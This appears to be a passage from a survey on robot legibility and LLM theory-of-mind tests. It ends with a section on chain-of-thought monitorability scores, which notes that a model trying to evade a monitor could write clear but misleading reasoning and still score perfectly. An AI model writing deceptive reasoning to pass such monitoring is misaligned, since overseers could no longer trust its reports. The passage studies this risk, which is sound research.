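A robot could describe its plan to a language model and ask how a person would see it, instead of relying on a hand-built observer model. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction*, tested this idea on the versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo available in late 2023. They wrote 20 short situations, one for each combination of five settings and four kinds of behavior: explicable, legible, predictable and obfuscating. In one, a robot could take a block to a place on its left or right. It picked up the block and took one step left, and the language model had to say whether an observer would find this legible.

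A hundred people, 20 for each setting, answered the same questions. They did fairly well except on legibility and predictability in a setting about loading packages onto a ship. GPT-4's answers didn't differ significantly from theirs, but a comparison based on 20 situations could easily miss a difference.

The researchers then added irrelevant details to the descriptions, such as a label on the robot that read "Not a Legible Agent", and GPT-4 made more mistakes on all four kinds of behavior. Next they added that the observer couldn't see the robot, which made "can't say" the correct answer, but GPT-4 gave it in only one of the 20 situations. It also switched between yes and no when they asked the same question ten times.

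To compare this with people, Verma and colleagues showed 20 new participants a video of a real robot carrying out the block example.

| Version of the video | Participants who answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% |
| Robot has a label too small to read | 85% |
| Robot blurred so that viewers can't see it act | 75% |

The remaining 25% in the blurred version said that the behavior wasn't legible, which is defensible because an observer can't learn anything from behavior they can't see. The repetition test is also weak evidence in the form the researchers emphasize, because they had set the model to its highest level of randomness. But GPT-4's failure when the observer couldn't see the robot is hard to dismiss, because the description included the fact it ignored.

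The review *Theory of Mind for Explainable Human-Robot Interaction* (December 2025) still cited this study as showing that language models aren't reliable at reasoning about other minds. By then the evidence was two years old, and much stronger models had replaced the ones tested. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) compares models that reason at length before answering with models that don't, using standard psychological tests and altered versions of them. Reasoning makes the answers more robust. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026), agents based on GPT-5 formed accurate beliefs at every level of recursion tested, an ability that the regress of signals and bluffs requires.

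Neither study used the robot situations, so they don't show how well a current model would judge a robot's behavior, but they do make the 2023 failures a poor guide to it. A new test would also need different questions. Verma and colleagues gave the model a definition of each property and sometimes told it what the observer expected, for example that the robot would take the shortest path, so the model only had to apply the definition. A robot meant to be explicable needs help with the earlier step of finding out what a person expects, and people expect different things from a complicated robot like HERB.

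### The legibility of written reasoning

Researchers now also use "legibility" for text that language models write. Many models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and a person or another program can read this chain of thought for signs that the model intends to misbehave. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, propose two scores for it, each from 0 to 4:

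- Legibility is whether the user who asked the question could follow the reasoning. Gibberish scores 0, and so does text entirely in a different language from the question.
- Coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning that the user would need to reach the same answer.

A language model does the scoring. When the researchers garbled the text of good examples, the legibility scores fell to half the maximum or less. They then scored five models only on difficult problems the models had solved, since a model may not need to write out its reasoning for an easy one. Average legibility was between 97% and 99.9% of the maximum, and average coverage was between 95% and 99%.

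Emmons and colleagues say that reasoning can be legible even if it is confused or gives no hint of the final answer. This differs from legibility in robotics because the reader doesn't have to pick a goal out of a set. A robot whose movements were all easy to follow but didn't reveal its goal would be illegible by Dragan and Srinivasa's definition.

The score also doesn't measure explicability in the sense of matching expectations, since it doesn't penalize reasoning that goes down wrong paths before finding the right one. It is closer to Zhang and colleagues' early version of explicability, in which people label each action with a task, because both measure whether a person can make sense of the steps.

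*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a different measure, which is close to predictability. It gives a weaker model the first part of a stronger model's reasoning and tests how well the weaker model can carry on from there. Fisac and colleagues' definition also involves completing a behavior from its prefix, but here the weaker model only has to succeed, not continue as the stronger model did. On the grid, an observer who took over after two moves up could succeed by taking any of six routes to B, but would probably fail to guess the robot's own route. The paper also scores reasoning for brevity, repetition and backtracking, which resembles the cost gap used for explicability.

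Of the four properties, Emmons and colleagues' legibility is closest to transparency as disclosure, but it covers only part of it. Theodorou and colleagues want an account of a robot to be both understandable and accurate. Legibility and coverage measure whether a reader can understand the text and reach the answer from it, but not whether the text reflects the process that produced the answer, which researchers call faithfulness. Emmons and colleagues leave faithfulness out because nobody can yet read a model's internal computation well enough to check it. They also warn that their scores describe models that aren't trying to evade a reader. A model that was trying to could write clear, complete but misleading reasoning and still get a perfect score.
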